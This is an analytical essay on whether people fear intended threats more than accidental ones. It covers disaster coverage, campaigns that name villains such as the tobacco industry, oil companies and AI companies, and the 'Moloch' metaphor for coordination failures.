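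Gilbert's essay makes an argument and cites no experiments. In *It's The End Of The World As We Know It And I Feel Fine* (2006), published on the website of his publisher, Random House, he wrote that an editor had phoned to ask why people weren't more alarmed about the climate, and "the answers came quickly". In a later interview broadcast by Spokane Public Radio, he said that people already affected by climate change are up in arms about it, as his theory predicts. But almost any theory would predict that farmers worry when their crops fail, so this is weak evidence for his.

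Terrorism and global warming differ in all four features, so comparing them can't show which feature matters. To test the premise about intention, we need to compare threats that differ in intention but are otherwise as similar as possible.

### Terrorism and deadlier accidents

Cato Unbound's *Getting Specifics* (2009) puts an American's lifetime chance of being killed by an international terrorist at one in 75,000. About 100 Americans a day were dying on the roads at the time, a lifetime risk of roughly one in 100. Spending was not proportional to these risks. In 2007 the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave a mean estimate of 50 deaths from domestic terrorism in the coming year and a median of zero. A blogger at Econlib (2007) concluded that the country was spending over a billion dollars per life saved.

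That conclusion is shaky because the 50 deaths are those expected even with the spending, and we don't know how many there would have been without it. A reader similarly objected that the estimate was static.

Viscusi's own survey is better evidence. He asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between reducing traffic deaths and reducing deaths from either terrorism or natural disasters. People valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as much as preventing one from a natural disaster, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities*. The gap remained after he accounted for how likely they thought each danger was.

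But respondents valued preventing a road death about as much as preventing a death from terrorism, although few road deaths involve an enemy. They had more to gain personally from safer roads, so the similar values may hide some extra concern about terrorism. Viscusi also suggested that people care less about victims of natural disasters who took risks expecting help or insurance to cover their losses. If so, part of the twofold gap reflects disapproval of the victims rather than fear of an enemy.

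*Predicting and modelling public response to a terrorist strike* describes an experiment with students in San Diego County that used 16 versions of a disaster at a local theme park. The versions varied whether terrorists were responsible, whether the harm came from an explosion or an infectious disease, and whether there were 0, 15 or 495 casualties. Terrorism and the type of harm most influenced how students expected to react. Motive mattered less, and the number of casualties made little difference once the researchers had accounted for the other factors.

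This supports Gilbert, since the students reacted more to terrorism than to hundreds more casualties. But some of the non-terrorist versions also described deliberate crimes, so "terrorism" conveyed more than intent. The word also suggests that the attackers may strike again.

*The Diffusion of Fear* (Burns and Slovic, 2008) used these survey results in a computer simulation of a city with a million adults, in which an anthrax release, a bomb or an accidental propane explosion killed about 500 people. Burns later cited this kind of simulation in *The Path Well Taken* (Cato Unbound, 2009) when he wrote that fear should be much greater after terrorism than after an accident or natural disaster. But Burns and Slovic had given each event a "risk signal" in advance, based partly on the survey and partly on conversations with emergency workers. They set it at 1 for anthrax, 0.8 for the bomb and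 0.3 for the propane explosion. The signal made up 85 per cent of the weighting that determined how intensely the authorities investigated, and investigation led to news coverage and then fear. So the simulation shows how fear might spread if people find terrorism more alarming, but it can't confirm that they do.

### Is it dread rather than intention?

Paul Slovic, the second author of that simulation, is better known for a different account of why some dangers frighten people. In research he summarised in 1987, people rated dozens of hazards on many scales, such as how new each one was and how much control they had over it. The ratings fell into two main groups. "Dread" combined the feeling of dread with lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. "Unknown risk" covered hazards that were new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to take effect. Hazards with high dread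 scores, such as nuclear power, were the ones people considered riskiest and most wanted the government to regulate.

Intention was not one of the main dimensions. Nuclear power frightens people although it involves no enemy, and so do plane crashes, even among people who drive without worrying. Anthrax also differs from influenza in more than intention, because most people have had flu and recovered.

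In *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010) used the same reasoning to ask how much the American government should pay to reduce the risk of terrorism. Agencies valued preventing one death at about $6.5 million on average, an estimate based largely on risks at work. Robinson and colleagues thought the right figure for terrorism might be twice as high, because people dread it more and see it as more ambiguous, less controllable and less voluntary. Those differences would account for a gap as large as Viscusi's without any reference to intention.

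People have also reacted differently to real attacks that were all deliberate, so intention can't explain the variation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and about 1,500 more people died on the roads as a result. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cycles of Dread* describes a smaller effect after the London bombings of 2005, when some commuters switched from the Underground to bicycles and cycling casualties rose by 214. A study of Spain found no comparable effect. The psychologist Peter Ayton suggested that people who are used to terrorism may dread it less, although Americans also had more opportunity to drive.

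Slovic's scales describe alarming hazards well, but they don't rule out a contribution from intention. An enemy who plans to strike again makes a danger harder to control, so intention may be one cause of dread. And if "dread" partly means being frightened, it can't fully explain why people are frightened.

### A volcano and a famine

News editors also have to choose between disasters that have no enemy. Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), examined 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002 and checked which ones appeared on American network television. They then estimated how many people each type of disaster had to kill to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one person:

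| Disaster | Number in sample | Share covered | Deaths needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 102 | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 559 | 33% | 2 |
| Storm | 1,175 | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 1,675 | 9% | 674 |
| Landslide | 310 | 7% | 882 |
| Epidemic | 737 | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 326 | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 38 | 3% | 38,920 |

The paper's introduction gives a figure of 40,000 for drought, but its detailed results show that this figure belongs to food shortages.

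The number is so large because of how the researchers calculated it. In their model, the chance of coverage rises by 0.0605 for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of the number of deaths. A food shortage starts with a chance 0.64 lower than a volcano's, so the deaths needed to make up the difference are

e^(0.64 / 0.0605) ≈ 39,000

A small error in the 0.64 greatly changes the answer. The sample had only 38 food shortages, and 3 per cent of 38 is about one. From the published margin of error, we can estimate that a food shortage needs between 700 and 400,000 times as many deaths as an earthquake to be as newsworthy. The famous ratio is therefore very uncertain, though the two types of disaster are unlikely to be equally newsworthy.

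Suddenness may explain this gap, but intention can't, because neither a volcano nor a food shortage has any. Andrew Natsios, who ran the American government's aid agency, wrote that slow disasters offer "fewer spectacular events to report on" than earthquakes or volcanoes do. But the researchers counted only stories from two days before a disaster to 40 days after it. A famine has no clear first day, and reporters may arrive months later, so this count probably missed some coverage of slow disasters.

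Landslides are also a problem for this explanation. They are as sudden as earthquakes, but they needed several hundred times as many deaths to get the same coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign media gave most attention to earthquakes, accidents and wildfires. They gave less to droughts and extreme temperatures, but also less to floods, which can arrive within hours. Suddenness, good pictures and novelty therefore probably all help a disaster get coverage.

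Coverage can also affect policy. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster during the Olympics, when there was less room for other news, had to kill three times as many people as one at another time to have the same chance of receiving American relief. The Olympics don't make disasters less severe, so officials probably respond to what is on television.

### Giving to victims

*Donating to disaster victims* (Zagefka, Noor and colleagues, 2011) found that people in Britain were more willing to donate when no one was to blame for a disaster, the opposite of what we would expect if an enemy made them care more. In the first study, 76 relatives of prospective students read about a storm that had flooded a fictional island. In one version, well-built dams failed because the storm was unusually strong. In the other, the dams were weak because officials had stolen some of the money for them.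 Readers' willingness to donate averaged 5.31 out of 7 in the first version and 4.55 in the second.

In another study, researchers gave 115 students £3 in 50p coins and let them donate any of it to famine victims. Students who read that armed conflict had caused the famine blamed the victims more than those who read that drought had caused it. Those who blamed the victims more also thought the victims were doing less to help themselves, and gave less.

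In the final study, all 196 participants read that rebels had destroyed several hundred villages. They gave £1.74 on average when the story said the villagers had stayed neutral and £1.40 when it said they had supported another militia. The rebels were villains in both versions, so the difference came from what participants thought of the victims.

Victim blame may be only part of the explanation. A donor who reads that officials stole the money for the dams has good reason to fear that they will steal the aid too. Real appeals show a similar pattern but differ in too many ways to settle the matter. New Internationalist reports that a joint British appeal raised £13.6 million for Darfur in 2007 and a later one raised £19 million for Syria. The appeal after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami raised almost £400 million, but the tsunami was also sudden and killed many foreign tourists.

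Gilbert could accept all of this, since his essay is about threats to ourselves. The British students were in no danger from the rebels, so they had no reason to be alarmed.

### COVID-19 and the ozone layer

COVID-19 threatened the people who had to respond to it. By early April 2020, governments had told about half the world's population to stay at home, and many people had begun to avoid shops and restaurants before anyone ordered them to. Fear of infection hardly depended on believing, as some people did, that the virus was a weapon. The pandemic therefore contradicts Gilbert's claim that "the smallest action captures our attention in a way that the largest accident doesn't". It fits the rest of his argument much better, because the danger was near and sudden. It also fits Slovic's account, because the virus was new, invisible, sometimes fatal and hard to control.

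The response to the ozone hole is harder to reconcile with Gilbert's argument. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was becoming much thinner each spring. The main cause was chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, whose makers had not set out to damage the atmosphere. The damage had built up over years, and much of the expected harm, such as additional skin cancer, lay in the future. Yet in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production of these chemicals, and they later agreed to phase them out.

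Fear of cancer may have helped bring about the ozone treaty, as Slovic's account would predict. But a treaty doesn't measure public alarm, and this one was relatively cheap to carry out because a small number of companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. Replacing coal, oil and gas is a much larger job. The ozone hole and global warming both lack an enemy, so intention can't explain why governments dealt with the ozone hole so much faster.

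### How much does intention explain?

People probably worry somewhat more about a threat when someone intends it. Viscusi found that people value preventing deaths from terrorism about twice as much as preventing deaths from natural disasters. That is a reasonable upper guess for the effect of intention, since dread and disapproval of victims may account for part of the gap. News coverage varies so much among disasters that have no enemy that intention can't be the main explanation for how much coverage a disaster gets. Donors can even give less when people caused the suffering. Policy depends on cost and news coverage as well as fear, so low spending on a threat is poor evidence that the public isn't worried about it.

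None of these studies compared how much the same person worries about a slow threat with an enemy and a slow threat without one. People tend to judge intended harm as larger, which gives some reason to expect a difference. But an enemy may not be enough to keep a slow threat in the news. Natsios complained that slow disasters give reporters little to show, and his examples were war as well as famine.

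## What happens when campaigners choose a villain on purpose?

Gilbert joked that global warming lacks a moustache, and some campaigners have deliberately tried to give such problems a human villain. Saul Alinsky, a Chicago community organiser, gave the best-known advice on how to do this in *Rules for Radicals* (1971). His thirteenth rule, as reprinted by Texas Politics, is "Pick the target, freeze it, personalize it, and polarize it."

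Freezing a target means refusing to let it pass the blame on. Alinsky admitted that officials often had some reason to do so, since so many of them share responsibility in a modern city, but he thought a campaign that followed the blame from office to office would get nowhere. He wanted the target to be a person because people find it hard to stay angry with an institution. In the 1930s, for example, union leaders fighting General Motors attacked its president, Alfred Sloan, by name. Polarising means presenting the target as entirely bad, although Alinsky expected organisers to know that this wasn't true and to compromise when the time came.

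So Alinsky was advising organisers to knowingly exaggerate a real person's role. Organisers who do this can still seek a remedy that isn't aimed at that person. General Motors recognised the car workers' union in 1937, and Sloan went on leading the company for years. The union had attacked him personally, but its agreement was with the company and would also bind his successors. In his twelfth rule, Alinsky told organisers to have a constructive alternative ready in case the opponent suddenly gave in and asked them what to do.

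### Injustice frames

In *Talking Politics* (1992), the sociologist William Gamson gave a more general account of why campaigns need opponents. He argued that people who take collective action share a way of understanding the problem. They feel that somebody has done an injustice, believe that acting together can change things, and see themselves as a "we", usually opposed to a "they". Without an opponent, he thought, the target tends to remain an abstraction such as hunger, disease or war.

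In a later essay in *Social Movements*, Gamson says the injustice component requires a concrete target, even if people pick the wrong one. People may think it unfair when rain ruins their parade, but they can't do much with anger at the weather. The target can be a company or a government agency, and it needn't be malicious, since greed or indifference can also make people indignant. It can even be acting under pressure from others, as long as it contributes to the harm.

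Part of this is true by definition, because Gamson defines an injustice frame as one that includes responsible human actors. His further claim, that people need such a frame before they will act, has counterexamples. From 1938, the March of Dimes got millions of Americans to give money and time to fight polio, which had no human culprit. Gamson could reply that its volunteers were raising money for research, not trying to get a policy changed. His claim is more plausible for protest than for collective effort in general.

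Gamson also saw a danger in his own advice. Large social forces shape people's lives, so a campaign that concentrates on a few culprits may misdirect people's anger and leave the cause of the harm alone. News coverage of the struggling American steel industry, for example, gave the public two targets, Japanese competitors and the consumer campaigners who had pressed for safety rules, but left out the steel companies' own decisions to stop investing. Gamson's solution was to choose targets who are connected to the larger forces and can affect them.

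### The "truth" campaign

The best-measured campaign against a corporate villain is "truth", an American campaign to stop teenagers from smoking. It began in Florida in 1998 and went national in 2000 under the American Legacy Foundation, which tobacco companies had paid for in a legal settlement with 46 states. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, describes the campaign's best-known advertisement, in which young people pile 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent one day's deaths from tobacco. The advertisements presented the industry as manipulating young people, rather than telling them not to smoke, so that a teenager who wanted to rebel could do it by refusing cigarettes.

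The settlement forbade the foundation from vilifying tobacco companies. One of them, Lorillard, accused it of doing so, but in 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the advertisements didn't amount to vilification. The advertisements mostly presented facts about the industry, including its own past statements.

*Evidence of a dose-response relationship between "truth" antismoking ads and youth smoking* (Farrelly, Davis and colleagues, 2005) estimated how much the national campaign reduced smoking. The researchers used annual surveys from 1997 to 2002 that asked about 50,000 pupils, aged roughly 13 to 18, whether they had smoked in the past 30 days. The campaign broadcast more advertising in some of the country's 210 television markets than in others. For each market, the researchers multiplied the percentage of teenagers reached by the number of times they could have seen an advertisement,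 and added up the results since the launch. They then compared smoking across markets and years, adjusting for cigarette prices, state spending on tobacco control, family background and other differences.

Smoking fell from 25.3 per cent of pupils in 1999 to 18.0 per cent in 2002. By setting exposure to zero in their model, the researchers estimated that it would have been 19.6 per cent without the campaign. The campaign's share of the fall was therefore

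(19.6 − 18.0) / (25.3 − 18.0) = 1.6 / 7.3 ≈ 22%

This amounts to about 300,000 fewer young smokers, though 78 per cent of the fall had other causes. The campaign showed little effect in spring 2000, a few months after its launch, but a clear one a year later, as we would expect if repeated advertising was responsible.

The markets weren't assigned at random, so pupils in places with more advertising may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Cheryl Healton, a co-author, also ran the foundation. In a second study, published in 2009, Farrelly's team followed 8,904 young people over several years and found that those in markets with more advertising were less likely to start smoking. This finding strengthens the case, although exposure still wasn't random.

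### Was it the villain?

These studies measured the effect of the whole campaign, and most of its advertisements contained more than an accusation. The body bags advertisement, for instance, showed both a culprit and a death toll. Pechmann and Reibling (2006), in *Antismoking advertisements for youths*, tried to test such elements separately. They randomly assigned 1,725 pupils at eight Californian schools to watch a television programme containing either one of eight types of anti-smoking advertisement or advertisements on other subjects.

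Advertisements attacking the tobacco industry did not significantly reduce the pupils' intention to smoke. Advertisements that showed young people suffering from serious smoking-related diseases did, except among pupils with conduct disorder. The advertisements showing suffering also made pupils more hostile to the industry. Dyadic completion predicts this hostility, because people who see a victim look for somebody who did the harm. Campaigners might therefore do better to show the victim and let the audience decide who is to blame.

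But the pupils saw the advertisements once and reported only what they intended to do. "Truth" ran for years, and its effect appeared only after many repetitions.

Other researchers have tried to isolate the villain's effect by studying what young people believe about cigarette companies. *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010* describes a comparison by Hersey and colleagues, in which young adults in states with aggressive anti-industry campaigns were more likely to say that cigarette companies lie. People with such beliefs tended to be less far along the path to regular smoking. *Anti-industry beliefs and attitudes mediate the effect of culturally tailored anti-smoking messages* cites evidence that hostility to the industry statistically accounts for the link between seeing the "truth" campaign and not smoking. As with Ames and Fiske's analysis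 of blame, the order could be reversed, and teenagers could come to dislike the companies after deciding not to smoke.

Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, found that young people who remembered "truth" were less likely to start smoking, while remembering the tobacco industry's own campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", made no significant difference. The industry's campaign had no villain, but it also told teenagers what to do, which "truth" avoided. Either difference could explain the result, or teenagers who dislike smoking may remember "truth" better.

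The effect may not last either. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) surveyed young people in Florida after the state campaign ended. Smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen among those aged 16 and over. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* (2021) found no link between seeing televised campaigns in the last year of school and starting to smoke by age 19 or 20.

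"Truth" also had an easier task than most campaigns about systemic harms. A teenager who turns against tobacco companies can refuse their cigarettes and get the full health benefit, whatever the companies or other teenagers do, but someone who turns against an oil company gains almost nothing if she alone gives up her car.

### From everyone's emissions to the oil companies

In the 2000s many climate campaigns asked people to cut their own emissions, and BP's advertising invited them to work out their carbon footprint. In a 2012 Rolling Stone article, Bill McKibben, a writer and co-founder of the climate group 350.org, proposed targeting the fossil-fuel industry instead, calling it "Public Enemy Number One". Earthjustice's *The New Math* quotes his argument that "movements require enemies" and that climate change had lacked them.

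Organizing Upgrade's *Call to Read and Discuss Global Warming's Terrifying New Math* gives the calculation behind this. Governments had agreed to keep warming below 2°C. To have about a four in five chance of doing so, humanity could emit roughly 565 more gigatons of carbon dioxide by the middle of the century. Burning the proven reserves of fossil-fuel companies, and of countries that behave like them, would release 2,795 gigatons. The share that had to stay in the ground was therefore

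1 − 565 / 2,795 ≈ 80%

McKibben's villain, the fossil fuel industry, was unusual because his case against it was mostly about incentives. A company whose value depends on selling its reserves will want to sell them whoever runs it. He therefore wanted to reduce the industry's political influence rather than replace its executives. He hoped it would then lose its special breaks and might stop opposing a carbon charge whose proceeds would go back to the public. His precedent was the American car industry, which had fended off stricter fuel-economy rules for decades until financial trouble weakened it.

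Later research gave campaigners a stronger accusation. In 2015 journalists revealed that Exxon's scientists had been warning its executives about global warming since the 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, found 16 temperature projections that the company's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the test, between 63 and 83 per cent matched what later happened. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of academic and government scientists. Meanwhile, the company publicly stressed uncertainty and disparaged climate models.

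Two of the three authors had supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies and had given expert help in lawsuits against the industry. This is a reason to check their work, which anyone can do by comparing the old graphs with the temperature record.

So a company that knew about the danger and promoted doubt anyway meets this report's definition of a villain. Campaigners who said so were correcting the record, because blaming everyone's emissions implies that commuters knew as much as the company did. Supran and Oreskes (2021) also argue that ExxonMobil's talk of consumer "demand" shifted responsibility to its customers, as tobacco companies had done with smokers. An ExxonMobil spokesperson dismissed that paper as part of a coordinated legal campaign, according to Scientific American's *Exxon Mobil's Messaging Shifted Blame for Warming to Consumers*.

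### What the oil companies can't explain

Even if companies talk about demand to protect themselves, the demand is real. Suppose one company decides to leave some of its oil in the ground. The price rises, so customers buy less, but other producers also pump more. Let d be the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 per cent, and s the percentage by which other producers increase output. If the company is a small part of the market, then

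fall in oil burned ≈ oil withheld × d / (d + s)

With illustrative values of d = 0.5 and s = 1, a company that withheld 3 million barrels a day would reduce the amount burned by only 1 million, because its rivals would supply the other 2 million. By the replacement test, the company's decision therefore matters, but much less than its sales suggest. A carbon charge avoids this problem where it applies, because it raises the cost of burning oil from any producer.

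Countries also face a coordination problem, since each would like the others to make the expensive cuts. Some of the reserves in McKibben's total belong to states such as Kuwait and Venezuela, which a campaign to sell company shares can't easily pressure. Athanasiou (2012), in *Global Warming's Terrifying New Math*, supported McKibben's plan but noted that other steps were needed too.

Campaigners can reply that demand depends partly on the companies, because the industry helped block policies that would have reduced it. This is a good reply, but it applies better to the industry than to any one firm. Supran and colleagues list evidence that the main oil and gas trade association, the coal industry, electricity companies and carmakers had also known about the danger for decades. If Exxon had been honest, others might still have spread doubt, though that wouldn't excuse Exxon.

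A voter who blames only the companies could reasonably conclude that a solution should cost her nothing, and she might then oppose the carbon charge that McKibben wanted. A campaign could prevent this by explaining the charge whenever it names the enemy. But if climate stories with villains really do spread further, people are more likely to pass on the part about the enemy than the explanation of the charge.

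### The devil shift

In 1987 the political scientist Paul Sabatier and his colleagues Susan Hunter and Susan McLaughlin described what they called the devil shift, in which people in a political conflict tend to see their opponents as more malicious and more powerful than they are. They surveyed people involved in environmental disputes around Lake Tahoe and found that people judged their opponents more harshly than others in the same disputes did, and tended to credit them with more influence.

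The comparison is imperfect because the other people's average opinion may be wrong. For example, a company's friends may judge it too kindly. The study also doesn't show that campaigns cause the devil shift, since people may join a campaign because they already think the worst of its target.

If polarising a target does make the shift worse, it could harm a campaign in two ways. People who exaggerate their opponents' wickedness may reject a compromise that would reduce the harm. Those who exaggerate their opponents' power may give up because they lose the belief that they can succeed, which Gamson considered as necessary as anger. Alinsky's private willingness to compromise offers some protection against the first problem, but only if the organiser doesn't believe the campaign's own message and followers accept the deal.

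A campaign against a person can also end too early, when that person leaves. Gamson warned that the public's anger is "safely assuaged" once the bad guys have gone. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, BP replaced its chief executive, Tony Hayward, who had become the face of the disaster. The presidential commission on the spill concluded that the root causes were systemic and that such a disaster could happen again without major reform. But the government did tighten its rules on offshore wells, so Hayward's departure didn't end the pressure for wider change.

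### Naming AI companies and their executives

AI campaigners have tried several kinds of target. In June 2025 two American watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*. It includes criticism of chief executive Sam Altman's integrity, but also covers plans to remove the limit on investors' profits, which would create an incentive that outlasts him. In the same month PauseAI, which wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of breaking a public safety commitment when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised that October, named no company. It called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses humans until it is safe and the public supports it.

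OpenAI's board had already dismissed Altman in November 2023, which was a rough test of what removing an executive can do. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs. Although the board wasn't acting for campaigners, the episode suggests that investors and employees can undo the removal of one person, and that much of the same work might have continued at Microsoft if he had not returned.

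In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office. He asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies agreed to stop too. This demand names a person but is consistent with the replacement test, because it doesn't depend on one company being able to end the race by leaving it. It is close to Gamson's recommendation to choose a human target and link it to the larger forces.

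The effect of such tactics is much harder to measure than the effect of "truth" was. Farrelly and colleagues could compare television markets with more and less advertising, but news of a protest outside one office reaches people everywhere, alongside other news about AI. Researchers could at least run a randomised experiment comparing an appeal that names an executive with one that describes competition between companies, and ask participants which remedies they support. The crash-report experiments give some reason to expect that naming the executive would shift blame more than it would change support for new rules.

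These campaigns also targeted things that companies had chosen to do. Suppose instead that 50 hospitals buy the same diagnostic system and it makes the same mistake in all of them. A campaigner could blame the supplier, but the supplier may have tested the system carefully, and each hospital may have had good reason to choose it.

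## Why call a coordination failure Moloch?

People who can find nobody to blame for a harm can still name the process that produced it. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used the name Moloch for coordination failures, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. He took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* (1956), in which Ginsberg asks what sphinx of cement and aluminium ate up people's imaginations and answers that it was Moloch. In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrifice their children.

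Many critics think Ginsberg's Moloch stands for capitalism. Alexander thought that was only part of it, and used the name for any competition that rewards people for giving up something they value. Those who give it up get ahead, so their rivals have to do the same or lose. Once everybody has given it up, nobody is ahead, but the thing they valued is gone. In an arms race, for example, two countries that both double their armies are no safer from each other and have less money for schools.

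### A thousand fish farms

Alexander's clearest example comes from Slate Star Codex's *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), which he had written about five years before reposting it on his blog. A thousand companies each run a fish farm on the same lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month. A filter removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If u farms have no filter running, the monthly profits are

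with a filter: 700 − u

without a filter: 1,000 − u

| Farms without a filter | Profit of a farm with one | Profit of a farm without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

An owner who switches off a filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from the extra waste, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. The other 999 farms lose $1 each. Once more than 300 farms have switched off their filters, even those farms earn less than the $700 each would have made if everyone had kept filtering. But any owner who switched back on alone would lose another $299.

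Alexander gives the name Steve to the first owner who switches off his filter. Replacing Steve would not help, because the next owner would stand to gain the same $299 by switching it off. Steve might count as a villain if he knows what his waste costs the others and doesn't care, but the other 999 owners might count as villains on the same grounds.

In the example, a voluntary pact fails because one owner stays out and earns $999, and others start to copy him. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't use a filter. The threat could be mild, since a fine of $300 a month would be enough to make switching off the filter unprofitable.

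On Slate Star Codex, Alexander compares the lake to the cod fishery off Newfoundland, which collapsed in the early 1990s. No crew wanted to catch less while its competitors took the rest. Alexander thought strict quotas could have saved the fishery, and they might have, but the quotas Canada set were too high. This was partly because scientists had overestimated the number of fish and partly because ministers sometimes allowed a larger catch than the scientists advised. The crews' incentives were much like those on the lake, but the fishery also had a government with the power to limit every crew's catch, and it made poor decisions.

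### A god with no mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, had already compared evolution to a god in *An Alien God* (2007). He points out that foxes seem designed to catch rabbits, and rabbits to escape foxes. Nobody would build a toaster with one part that sends electricity to the coils and another that blocks it. Quarrelling gods would explain this conflict better than a single designer would. Natural selection explains it better still, because fox genes spread among foxes and rabbit genes among rabbits, with nothing in charge of both.

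Yudkowsky then shows that this "god", evolution, can't be reasoned with. Old elephants starve when their last teeth wear out. A painless death wouldn't harm the species, since these elephants will have no more young, so a human designer could easily be persuaded to provide one. But with evolution, he writes, "There's no one to argue with." Evolution can't plan either. The human retina has its nerves in front of its light-sensitive cells, which leaves a blind spot, and no single mutation could reverse this arrangement without blinding the animal. He compares evolution to Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

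Popper thought that believers in conspiracies had put powerful people in the place of Homer's gods. Yudkowsky and Alexander bring back a god, but tell their readers not to believe in it. A story that presents its villain as real gives people someone to expose or punish. Yudkowsky instead invites his readers to plead with evolution so that they notice nobody is listening. Alexander likewise says that nobody really thinks an ancient demon causes everything, and that imagining the system as an agent makes it easier to see how unlike an agent it is.

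It is hard to write a whole essay about Moloch without giving it intentions. In one sentence, Alexander calls competition and optimization blind, idiotic processes that "fully intend" to leave humanity nothing. Elsewhere he writes that Moloch wants us dead. He presumably means this figuratively, as Dawkins did when he called genes selfish, but a reader could understandably start to picture an enemy.

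### When talk of aims predicts well

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to judge such language without first deciding what has a mind. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as designed, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as having beliefs and aims, and predict that it will act rationally on them.

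The intentional stance works well for a chess program. Few people could predict its next move from its circuits or code, but anyone who assumes that it wants to win and picks the best move will often be right. If its opponent blocks one attack, the program searches for another. This flexibility is a good sign that talk of aims will be useful.

Dennett defended talk of Mother Nature's reasons, and treating evolution as an agent does lead us to expect that a rabbit's legs will be good for running. But it misleads us when we credit evolution with human foresight or kindness. *An Alien God* says this is why amateurs make so many wrong predictions about evolution. They think of an improvement they would like, then look for a reason why it would help an animal reproduce.

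The stance helps us predict what the owners on the lake will do. If we assume that each wants more profit, we can expect them to turn their filters off, and to turn them back on if there is a $300 fine. The stance works badly for the lake as a whole, because something that wanted dirty water would try to get round the fine, whereas the owners will willingly keep the water clean once it is profitable.

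They may still look for other ways to save money, such as cheaper feed that harms the fish. "Moloch will find a way" is a reasonable warning to whoever writes the rules, because people with aims really are searching for gaps in them. But we can't know from the warning which gap they will find, or whether closing it would be expensive.

### Share prices that climb

Talk of aims can also make people expect a pattern that isn't there. Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006), in *Metaphors and the market*, compared agent and object metaphors in reports on share prices. Agent metaphors describe a price as acting ("the Dow fought its way upward"), and object metaphors describe it as a thing moved by forces ("the Nasdaq dropped off a cliff"). In their first study, students saw graphs of share prices with commentary that used agent metaphors, object metaphors or neither. Those who read agent metaphors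 were more likely than the others to expect the trend to continue.

Morris and colleagues think this happens because people explain an action by something lasting inside the actor, such as a goal. If people hear that the Dow "fought" its way up today, they presumably infer that it has a goal of rising and will keep rising tomorrow. But today's movement in the market is almost no help in predicting tomorrow's, so investors had no good reason to expect the trend to continue.

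Columbia Business School's *When Talking Stocks, Mind Your Metaphors* warns that such commentary can damage investors' portfolios. The first study measured people's expectations, not their losses, though Morris and colleagues cite research showing that people who trade more often tend to earn less.

They also found that in end-of-day reports on CNBC, commentators used agent metaphors more often when the market rose than when it fell, especially if the rise was steady. The pattern held in both rising and falling periods of the market, and in a laboratory experiment where participants played the commentator. So in this setting people tend to personify good news, and when the market drops, commentators are more likely to describe it as a falling object than as a villain.

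The finding gives some reason to worry about the Moloch metaphor, because a reader who pictures a race to the bottom as the work of a hungry god may expect it to last longer than the incentives justify. But the finding comes from one-line descriptions of prices and may not apply to a long essay that explains its own metaphor. Metaphors without agents can mislead people too. Morris and colleagues mention that many Americans think a thermostat works like an accelerator pedal, so they set it too high, hoping to heat the house faster.

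### What readers do with the name

The best argument for the name is that it makes an abstract structure easy to remember and recognise. The old god suits it because people caught in this kind of trap also give up what they love in return for power. One reader of Alexander's essay wrote that so much of what is wrong with the world is "the fault of no one", and that having the word had changed how they saw it. Another was confused and asked what they were meant to have learned. These are only two comments, but Gehring and Grigoletto's experiments give a more general reason for doubt. Adding characters to a story helped people remember the characters but not the facts, so readers may remember Moloch and forget the $299.

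The name can also turn anger away from individuals and towards incentives. Alexander describes a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more but would lose customers to cheaper rivals. He argues that such employers aren't necessarily greedy, because rivals who paid less would replace a generous one. This is the replacement test again, and it points to a remedy that applies to every manufacturer at once, such as a minimum wage.

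But Alexander says that Moloch sets business practices and "no one else has any choice in the matter". Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on another blog, objects that sweatshop owners may not care much about their workers, in which case the owners' preferences, not a failure to coordinate, would explain the bad conditions. To find out which, we would need to know whether an owner who paid for fire exits could stay in business. Alexander's argument assumes competition so fierce that nobody has money to spare. Few real markets are like that, and an executive with a healthy profit who blames Moloch is making an excuse.

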